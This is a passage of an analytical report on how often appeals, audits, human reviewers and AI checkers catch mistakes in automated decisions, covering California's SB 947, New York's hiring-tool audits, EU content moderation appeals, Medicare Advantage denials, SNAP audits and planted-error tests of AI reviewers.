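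The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the worker that it relied primarily on an automated system, and the worker can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

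The corroboration rule has a gap because it lets a reviewer rely on the same data that produced the output, without consulting other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If software had flagged Lambert's ten hours, a reviewer could have compared the timesheets with the tracker data again and found that they supported the accusation. Only a conversation with his line manager would have exposed the mistake, which the law allows but does not require. A conscientious reviewer might still decide that the output was incomplete without that conversation.

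The law may also miss some language models. It covers systems that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". A chatbot that recommends dismissal seems to fit, but one that only summarises six interviews may not, even though its summary could affect the outcome just as much.

The burden of proof is more favourable to workers. In a case about the corroboration rules, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This should make it harder for a company to win just by saying that a manager was involved. The Amsterdam court similarly refused to accept Uber's claim of human involvement without proof.

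Enforcement looks weaker. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can order other remedies. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) includes successive versions of the bill, which show that lawmakers removed a worker's right to sue for damages and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Lawmakers also replaced a worker's right to 12 months of their own data with a right to a description. A description may show that the system used tracker data, but the worker would need the entries themselves to find a wrong time or date.

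### How many violations did New York's enforcers miss?

An audit in New York gives a rare indication of how much a regulator can miss. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. It requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

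The state comptroller's auditors examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Their December 2025 report covered 32 companies that the city's enforcers had also reviewed. The enforcers had found one instance of potential non-compliance, and the auditors found 17 that the enforcers had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

If all 18 were real violations, the enforcers detected 1 in 18, or about 6%. If only half of the 17 were real, the rate was about 11%. Both rates are well below the one-third of errors that physicians caught in AI-drafted messages, although checking whether a company has published an audit ought to be easier than spotting a missed diagnosis. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling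 of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

The true rate could be lower. In a newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their AI use or publish bias audits. From outside, a company that secretly uses a hiring tool can look the same as one that doesn't use any. The auditors may have missed some of those companies too, and any violation that both groups missed is not among the 18.

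The audit also measured compliance with rules about bias audits and notices, not mistakes about individual people. An employer could publish everything the law requires and still reject a qualified applicant because a tool misread a CV. But the audit suggests a problem for California's new law. If an employer doesn't send the required notice, a dismissed worker may not know that software was involved and so have little reason to complain. The Labor Commissioner would then have to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

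## How often do content moderation appeals correct mistakes?

Employers publish almost nothing about their internal rulings, but large social media platforms in the EU must publish how many posts they remove, how many users complain and how many complaints succeed. Facebook's figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrongful removals are reversed after users complain.

### From removal to independent review

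Suppose a football fan's post quotes and condemns a racist insult shouted at a player, and the platform's software removes the post as hate speech. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the platform must send the fan a statement of reasons and file a copy, without the post, in a public database. The fan can then complain to the platform, which may use software to help with the complaint but may not decide it with software alone.

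A user who is still dissatisfied with a platform's decision can turn to a certified dispute body. According to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, there are nine such bodies, and platforms cover the costs. Their rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up can also turn to these bodies.

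The fan is better placed than Mrs Hallam was to spot the mistake, because the whole file is a post the fan wrote. But in Shavell's theory, the burden of appealing deters people who know they deserved to lose, and that burden is light here. A complaint may take only a minute, so platforms probably receive plenty of hopeless ones.

### How many wrongful removals do complaints put right?

Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled the platforms' filings for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome. The rate varied widely between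 companies, at 46.2% for TikTok and 9.6% for YouTube.

Users never contest most moderation decisions. Platforms filed 3.8 billion statements of reasons in a recent 180-day period, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. That total is a poor guide to social media, though, because Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month (Maynard, *DSA Transparency Database*).

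A single platform gives a fairer comparison. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, when Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other items in the EU, excluding adverts and items for sale. Users complained about 2.25 million removals, or 9.5%, and Facebook restored about 786,000 items, equal to 35% of the complaints and 3.3% of all removals. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

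To turn this into a detection rate, we need to know how many removals were wrong. Meta now publishes an estimate of its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook worldwide, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the same rate applied to the EU removals a year earlier, about 2.1 million of them were wrong. Complaints would then have corrected at most 37% of the mistakes, or about 18% if only half of the restorations corrected an error.

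This estimate is rough because it combines a worldwide figure with an EU figure from a different year and relies on Meta's own judgement of what counts as a mistake. The published data on insurance denials are not enough for even a rough estimate like this one.

Meta also presents its mistakes in a more flattering way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. Both figures can be right. If a platform removes 1% of posts and 9% of those removals are mistakes, it wrongly removes 0.09% of all posts. The 9% is more useful to a user whose post was removed, because it is the share of removals that were mistakes.

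### What do platforms report about their software?

Software makes most first decisions on the biggest platforms. It carried out 81% of the Facebook removals described above. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026).

Platforms must also report how accurate this software is. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches.

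If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them and wrongly remove about 22 other posts. It would classify 99.95% of all posts correctly while missing nearly half of the violations, so accuracy is close to useless as a measure when most posts are harmless.

Some of the reported figures are hard to believe. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for adverts. The first figure would mean that its software caught three in every 2,000 violations by users. A difference in definitions or a reporting mistake seems more likely.

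TikTok told regulators that its precision was 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of its software's removals were wrong. But in the same half-year it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, or 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative. The two percentages don't cover exactly the same decisions, and some complaints came from people who wanted a post removed. Still, TikTok received only about six complaints for every 100 of those actions, so most were never challenged. Either its true error rate was well above 2.4%, or many of the reversals didn't correct an error.

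### What Appeals Centre Europe found

Dispute bodies provide an opinion from outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, is based in Dublin. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its reviewers check whether the platform followed its own rules. This is the relevant standard for nearly all moderation, as the European Commission reports that platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms.

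| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned after seeing the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a post up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | About 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% |

One of the 52% was a Czech artist's photograph of a nude person with blurred nipples, which Meta's rules allow. Meta restored it three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

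In most cases the reviewers never saw the content. If a platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default. It made 7,378 default decisions, 72% of the total.

Default decisions have to be left out of an estimate of errors because they are evidence about the platform's cooperation, not about whether the post broke the rules. Counting them all as overturned would raise the centre's overturn rate from 59% to 88%, and counting them all as correct decisions by the platform would lower it to 17%, but there is no basis for either assumption.

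Even without them, the remaining cases aren't representative. If a platform sends nothing, reviewers can still follow the user's link to a post that was left up, but not to one that is gone. Posts left up therefore make up most of the reviewed cases, and suspensions are almost absent. If the three rates in the table held for every eligible dispute, the overall figure would be about 49%. But the suspension rate comes from fewer than 150 cases, and the platforms determined which ones. They might have found it easiest to send posts that clearly broke the rules.

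Users also choose which disputes to bring. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up, and won 68% of them. Without those cases, the overturn rate for posts left up would have been about 58%, so they don't explain most of that rate. Individual users' choices could reconcile the centre's 52% overturn rate for removals with Meta's precision figure, which suggests that 9% of removals are wrong. Both figures could hold if people whose posts were wrongly removed were about 11 times as likely as others to bring a dispute.

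Some disagreements also reflect judgement more than error. The centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but only 31% of those about misinformation.

### Why so few suspensions get a real review

People who lose an account can lose their income or years of photographs. Suspensions were the centre's most common type of eligible dispute. The centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. It reports that platforms sometimes can't find the post, send the user's profile text instead, or argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the DSA's dispute system. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts.

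When a user wins by default, the ruling is not based on a review of the evidence. The platform has little reason to reverse its decision, and the centre receives complaints from users every week.

A YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News that the company withheld content because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, and that it would not share users' data without an agreement that complied with EU privacy law. That was a legitimate concern, since posts can contain sensitive information about other people. The two sides have since signed an agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content. The company still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

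Hughes (2026) reports in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are negotiating common standards that could help. Hughes runs the Appeals Centre and so has an interest in the outcome.

### Do other dispute bodies get similar results?

| Decisions | Against the platform |
|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | 59% |
| User Rights, substantive legal review | 72% |
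| User Rights, all concluded cases | 84% |
| Rulings on Facebook that Meta received, first half of 2025 | 60% of 491 |
| Closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| All very large platforms, second half of 2025 | 85% of 7,770 |

User Rights, a Berlin body, also has the default problem. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. Its 72% is therefore a better figure to compare with the Appeals Centre's 59%. The two bodies see different cases, so the gap doesn't show that either is too lenient. Eder and colleagues, who include User Rights staff, treat both User Rights figures as evidence that outside review is needed, though the 72% supports that argument much better than the 84%.

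The 85% in the last row comes from Maynard and probably also includes many default decisions. Platforms reported 14,989 outside disputes in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided.

Low awareness is part of the reason, and the Appeals Centre wants platforms to mention dispute bodies more clearly in their notices and complaint pages. Dispute bodies also reject many of the cases they receive. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the DSA's rules on such disputes.

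### Do platforms carry out the rulings?

A ruling corrects a mistake only if the platform acts on it. Meta reports that it implemented 32% of the 491 outside decisions it received on Facebook in the first half of 2025. That is fewer than 160 cases, compared with 786,000 items it restored after internal complaints.

User Rights measured how often users got what they asked for, either because the platform gave way early or followed a ruling. The rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. This variation suggests that companies can follow the rulings and that some choose not to. Meta could correctly reply that the law gives it the right to disagree.

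The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Platforms rejected the rest or did not reply. After a Champions League match in March 2026, another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of these and ruled against Meta in all of them, but several of the comments were still online.

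The early stage of a dispute may help users more than the ruling. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. The football fan, for example, could simply write, "I was quoting the insult to condemn it." Platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was over half at one platform and around 2% at another.

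### Complaints about posts left up

Facebook granted 35% of internal complaints from people whose content it had removed, but only 10% of the 1.9 million from people who had reported someone else's content. The Appeals Centre, an outside reviewer, instead disagreed with platforms more often about posts left up than about removals.

In *Rights Without Reach* (2025), HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, describes a test in which it reported illegal content to large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and pursued complaints when they refused to act. Arimont's question to the European Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), cites HateAid's finding that 24% of its complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. After HateAid had used every available remedy, platforms had removed only 57% of the content.

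Internal review may therefore be worse at finding rule-breaking posts that stayed up than at finding wrongful removals. But many ordinary users report posts simply because they dislike them, which would also produce a low success rate. HateAid's reports were presumably more careful, although the group judged for itself which posts were illegal.

### Did a person review the complaint?

Outsiders can't easily check compliance with the ban on fully automated complaint decisions. Meta's median time for deciding a complaint on Facebook or Instagram was 0.9 hours. That includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show whether a person studied the post for ten minutes or clicked a button after two seconds.

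Staff numbers don't rule out human review of complaints. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and had about 3,700 moderators for the EU. If the moderators had split the complaints equally and worked every day, each would have decided about 23 a day. A person can review that many, but the same moderators also make the first decisions on content.

Reviewers may soon have less time for each complaint. TikTok had 41% fewer EU moderators in the first half of 2026 than in October 2024, according to Drecksler. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in 2026. Some languages already had few reviewers. In 2025 Meta listed only one for Maltese, the language in which Facebook later reversed the highest share of automated actions, 24.7%.

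A platform could also comply on paper by having someone approve the software's recommendation on each complaint, much as Cigna's doctors approved batches of denials. Arimont asked the Commission how it enforces the rule. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, pointed to continuing action against Facebook, Instagram and X, according to MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026). The Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions breaches the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Neither her answer nor the finding shows how a regulator would tell a real human review from a nominal one. Computer logs could help, just as they could help show whether insurers' doctors read the files.

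### Does AI make more mistakes than people do?

On Facebook, appeals against nudity removals succeeded three times as often as appeals against bullying removals. Software removed nearly all the nudity but few of the bullying posts, so these figures seem at first to show that automated removals are overturned more often.

| Reason for removal | Removed by software | Users complained | Complaints that succeeded | Removals reversed |
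|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% | 1% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 8% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 24% | 54% | 13% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4% |

The other rows don't fit the pattern. Software removed about half of the posts in both the fraud and hateful conduct categories, yet complaints about fraud removals succeeded more than four times as often. The type of rule evidently matters a great deal. A second reviewer can check whether a photograph shows a nipple, but may hesitate to overrule a colleague about whether a joke was cruel.

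Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta rightly treats this as only an approximate indicator of accuracy. It gives no equivalent rate for human decisions, so the 4.1% could be better or worse than its moderators' rate.

The public database can't fill this gap, because platforms label automation inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. The entries also don't identify the post, so researchers can't match a first decision to the result of a complaint.

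Platforms could do this matching themselves and publish reversal rates for decisions by software and by people within each category. The comparison would still be imperfect, because platforms send the harder posts to people. To isolate the effect of AI, a platform would have to assign similar posts to software or moderators at random.

Meta argues for more automation by saying that newer AI makes fewer mistakes. It says language models helped reduce nudity from about 0.10% of Facebook views in late 2025 to about 0.07% in mid-2026. This drop reflects fewer missed violations, so it doesn't show whether wrongful removals became rarer. Software can also make many mistakes at once. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in late 2025.

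### Users outside the EU

Users in Brazil or the United States can usually complain to the platform, but they can't appeal to a dispute body under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and later reinstated 8.4 million, or about 5%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Most users whose videos stayed down would have no option left except going to court.

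Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions independently. The board fully reviews only a small number of cases, so it can't be a general check on individual mistakes. But Meta has committed to following the board's rulings on particular posts, whereas it can reject those of EU dispute bodies.

The board's wider influence comes from its recommendations. Writing for Meta, Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. Meta has committed to implementing 80% of these or exploring whether it can, but this count is generous because exploring an idea may change nothing. One successful recommendation led Meta to give users more specific notices when it removes content after a government report. These notices can help many people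 recognise a mistake, including those who never reach the board.

The board has also agreed for the first time to examine how Meta disables accounts. It can question Meta's general approach, but thousands of EU users with suspended accounts are still waiting for someone independent to review the posts in their cases.

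## Do random audits, planted errors and AI checkers find what appeals miss?

When people don't appeal, there is no record of whether the decision against them was wrong. Without waiting for a complaint, auditors can re-examine a random sample of decisions, an institution can plant known mistakes in its reviewers' work, and an AI checker can read every file. An audit mainly measures errors, so if auditors re-examine 500 of an insurer's 100,000 denials, the other 99,500 patients benefit only if the insurer acts on the findings.

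### How to audit a decision without being led by it

The most reliable design is blind re-decision, in which the auditor decides the case from scratch without knowing the outcome. At Mrs Hallam's insurer, it could work like this:

1. A computer draws denials at random from a complete list.
2. An independent doctor receives each file as it stood on the day of the denial, but not the AI's summary, the predicted discharge date or the denial letter.
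3. The doctor decides the request under the coverage rules in force that day.
4. A second doctor decides some of the same files, also blind.
5. The auditors compare these decisions with the insurer's.

The doctor needs all 130 pages, because someone who starts from the summary won't know that it leaves out the nurse's note. Hiding the outcome also matters, because a doctor who has just read that the patient's mobility scores were good may look for evidence that supports this.

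The second doctor's review shows how often auditors disagree with each other. If two doctors disagree on 10% of files and an auditor disagrees with the insurer on 13%, much of the 13% may be ordinary difference of judgement.

### How many cases are enough?

If auditors re-decide 300 random cases and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. When auditors find no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate limit. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

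A different formula applies when auditors want to estimate the rate itself. For an expected rate *p* and a margin *d* on either side, the number of cases they need for 95% confidence is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

| Margin around a 13% error rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 6 percentage points | 121 |
| 3 percentage points | 483 |
| 1.5 percentage points | 1,931 |
| 1 percentage point | 4,345 |

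Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The size of the institution hardly matters, so 483 files would be enough for an insurer with 50,000 denials or five million. Very small institutions are the exception, since an employer that dismisses 40 people a year can have someone re-examine all 40.

A sample large enough to estimate the overall error rate may still be too small to show a pattern within one group. If 5% of refused patients live alone, 483 files would include about 24 of them, too few to tell whether the discharge tool treats them worse. Auditors who suspect that it does can draw extra files from that group and give each of the group's files less weight when calculating the overall rate.

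### One week of Medicare Advantage denials

For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general's staff randomly selected 250 denials of prior authorization that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. They dropped three that didn't qualify, and coding experts and physicians examined the rest. The reviewers objected to 33 of the 247, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the staff estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits the sample reasonably well, was 8.9% to 19.3%.

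The same files give a rare direct estimate of how many wrong denials insurers later correct. The 15 insurers issued an estimated 1,631 wrong denials that week and reversed 343 of them within three months, mostly because a patient or doctor appealed. That is a detection rate of about 21%. This rate is rough because few of the sampled denials were both wrong and reversed, and some appeals may have come later. The insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that anyone had appealed, but most people had not appealed.

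The audit also gives a rough indication of how many reversals correct an error. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 5.7% of their prior authorization denials after an appeal. In the audited week, 2.8% of denials were both wrong and later reversed. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about half of reversals corrected an error. But the figures cover different periods and somewhat different insurers, and the margin of error on the 2.8% is wide enough that the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly all.

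The review was not blind, because insurers supplied the files with their reasons for each denial, and the coding experts checked those reasons against the rules. The procedure also favoured the insurers. One physician could clear a denial by finding the care unnecessary, but the auditors could fault a denial on medical grounds only if three physicians agreed that the care was necessary. Both features probably made the estimate too low.

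The inspector general's estimate of wrong denials may be too high because of the standard used. Many of the faulted denials relied on insurers' own clinical criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Medicare's administrators said that insurers may add criteria that don't contradict the rules, and the inspector general couldn't tell whether some of these would have been acceptable. According to ThinkAdvisor, the insurers' trade group called the report misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. A high approval rate limits how many patients are harmed by wrong denials, but it doesn't make any particular denial more likely to be right.

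One insurer had refused a Botox treatment for incontinence, saying it lacked information about the patient's earlier use of the drug. The audit found that the records were already in the file. Without the audit, it might have looked as if the doctor hadn't sent them, much as Mrs Hallam's insurer could call the nurse's note "new documentation".

In a separate sample of refused payments, the auditors asked an insurer for the file on a physical therapy provider's $108 bill. The insurer discovered only then that a programming mistake had made its software pick the wrong taxpayer number, so the provider appeared to be outside its network. It told the auditors that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. If the provider had appealed instead, the insurer might have paid the bill without fixing the software.

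The auditors did not compare decisions made with and without AI, and their sample predates many of the tools now in use. No newer figure of the same kind seems to exist. Medicare's administrators review samples of denials every year but don't calculate an error rate. In its 2026 report on nursing facilities, HHS OIG counted appeals and reversals but could only express concern about denials that nobody appealed.

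### Food benefits: auditing payments as well as refusals

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, has permanent random audits, which Chohlas-Wood (2026) describes in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors go through the case file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. The interviews can turn up evidence that never reached the file, so even a perfect re-reading of the file would miss it.

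These audits cover overpayments, which few recipients would appeal. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the payment error rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. This rate is the money overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits, not the share of households with a wrong decision.

A separate audit covers refusals, suspensions and terminations. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reports that 44.5% of them had a fault in fiscal 2023, and FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives 43.81% for the following year. Both figures count late decisions, unclear notices and procedural slips as well as wrong decisions, so they are not rates of wrongful refusal. Rejecting a household with far too much income to qualify would count as a fault if the rejection letter was confusing.

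From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more are due to pay part of their benefit costs. FRAC objects that this punishes payment errors without rewarding states for giving eligible people access. The objection is reasonable, because a state could lower its payment error rate by turning away applicants with complicated incomes, and any wrongful refusals would appear only in the other audit.

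### A simulation of AI-aided review

Chohlas-Wood used the SNAP audit records to simulate a check in which an experienced worker reviews some cases again before the state pays. The agency has to choose which cases to review. A statistical risk model can rank them by how likely they are to contain an error. A language model could instead flag a specific discrepancy, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income a caseworker entered.

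The errors in the simulation, and their recorded causes, come from real audits. The performance of the AI and the reviewers is assumed:

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| AI flags an error that is visible in the file | 80% of the time |
| A flag points to a real error | 80% of the time |
| Reviewer corrects a real error that the AI flagged | 80% of the time, with 5 minutes per flag |
| Reviewer without a flag corrects the errors in one part of a case | 50% of the time, with 10 minutes per part |
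| AI flags income that the household never reported | Never |

Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the 6% threshold. Using flags and risk scores together brought 26 of them below it, using risk scores alone brought 25, and using flags alone brought 19. In jurisdictions where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, using risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

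Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions. A flag leads to a correction 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so each correction takes about eight minutes of checking. Without flags, if one in five of the parts checked contains an error, each correction takes 100 minutes. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, the combination still had the advantage in most places. But no AI read a case file, and Chohlas-Wood leaves open how reliable AI would be at this task. The 80% correction rate also looks high given that the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of faulty drafts, although a reviewer with a specific flag has an easier job.

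### Planting errors in everyday work

An institution could plant errors year-round, rather than for a single experiment as researchers do. An insurer, for example, could take closed cases with an agreed right answer, delete a key fact from the AI's summary or add a false one, and mix these cases into a reviewer's normal work. It would also need to include unaltered cases to count false alarms, and to stop decision letters in the test cases from reaching patients.

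The results of a planted-error test would help an institution interpret its reviewers' ordinary corrections. If a team catches 20 of 50 planted errors, its detection rate is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 54%. If the same team corrects 30 real errors in 1,000 drafts, the drafts probably contained about 75 errors (30 / 0.4), of which about 45 went out uncorrected. Based on the confidence interval, the total could plausibly be from 56 to 107.

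Planted errors work as a test only if they are about as hard to find as real ones, and their difficulty is easy to misjudge. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers to test AI checkers, but the first set was so basic that it could not separate good checkers from bad ones. For later versions, Litvak also deleted passages, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

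Planted errors might also give reviewers a reason to stay alert. In Lijo's example, a full check was worth the time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. If the AI gets 2% of drafts wrong and the insurer plants errors in another 4%, the total rises to 6%. A reviewer held responsible for missing either kind of error should then find checking worthwhile, though this is a prediction from the model rather than an experimental result.

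### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two independent reviewers can provide an estimate of the total even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose both read the same 500 files. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all errors, then 24 is 60% of the total:

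30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose both worked from AI summaries that left out the decisive evidence in 20 further cases. Neither reviewer could find the errors in those cases, so their lists and the estimate of 40 would stay the same. The true total would be 60, and the first reviewer's detection rate would be 50%, not 75%.

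Even a partial overlap in which errors reviewers find easy makes the estimate too low. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers. Two of their AI reviewers found about 125 and 108 of them. The published correlation between the two implies that both reviewers found about 87 of the same errors. The formula gives 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155 errors, which is 22 fewer than were planted.

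### How many planted errors do AI checkers catch?

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. From one paper, for instance, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

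The study did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments while catching its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked them.

To check for false alarms as well as missed errors, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave AI reviewers both altered and clean copies. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, did best on astrophysics. Three leading models given the same one-sentence instruction differed by about 50 percentage points, so a statement that "AI checked the file" means little without details of which AI was used and how.

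Their results suggest that a checker can catch more citation errors if its design forces it to read the cited papers. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have downloaded the papers that a text cited but never did. Skepthical, which had to read them, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Forced reading made no clear difference in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better.

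An AI checker can be right about most of the mistakes it flags and still miss many others. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on published AI papers. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they examined, or 83%, but the checker caught only 60% of 90 planted errors.

The clearest evidence that AI checkers miss omissions comes from clinical notes. Fox and colleagues altered notes of medical consultations by removing, adding or changing one fact, then asked an AI judge to compare each note with the transcript. They tried eight versions of the judge. When a note contained something false, the judge rated it below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When something was missing, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Asking the judge eight times and averaging the answers helped only a little.

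The AI judge did better when Fox and colleagues had it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version caught 25% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%.

| Test | Planted errors | Caught by the best system | That system's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
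| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 3% of flags on clean copies |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | 13% of flags on clean copies |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI research | 90 | 60% (one system) | 17% of flags on published papers |
| Fox and colleagues, omissions in clinical notes | 293 | 37% | 6% of complete notes |

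Only the last row gives false alarms as a share of correct documents. Suppose 50 of an insurer's 1,000 summaries omit an important fact. A checker with the rates in that row would catch about 18 of the 50 and wrongly flag 59 of the other 950. A reviewer who followed up every flag would find a real omission about one time in four. Checking every flag may be worth the effort if each one shows which fact seems to be missing.

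### Would this work on a case file?

The listing method could suit Mrs Hallam's case, because her long file and its one-page summary resemble the transcript and the note. The AI would list the facts in her file that matter for a safe discharge, then look for each one in the summary. A consultation transcript is short enough for a model to list nearly everything in it, but with a 130-page file the AI would still have to recognise that a third-floor home without a lift is one of the facts that matter.

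Invented facts should be easier to catch. A checker with the whole file could look for a therapist's record of Mrs Hallam climbing twelve stairs and report that there is none. It could do the same for a false quotation in a dismissal letter or an invented exhibit in an arbitral award.

Evidence that nobody collected is harder to catch. Lambert's employer never asked his line manager about the disputed hours, so the most important statement in the case was not in the file. A good checker might notice that an obvious witness was missing, but the errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were similar, because finding them required asking about something the document did not mention.

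A checker that reads one file at a time is also poorly suited to catching a scoring tool's repeated mistakes, which show up only across many patients.

All these tests used models from 2025 or 2026, and newer models may well catch more. There seem to be no published tests like these on awards, dismissal letters or insurance denials.

### Does a checker share the first model's mistakes?

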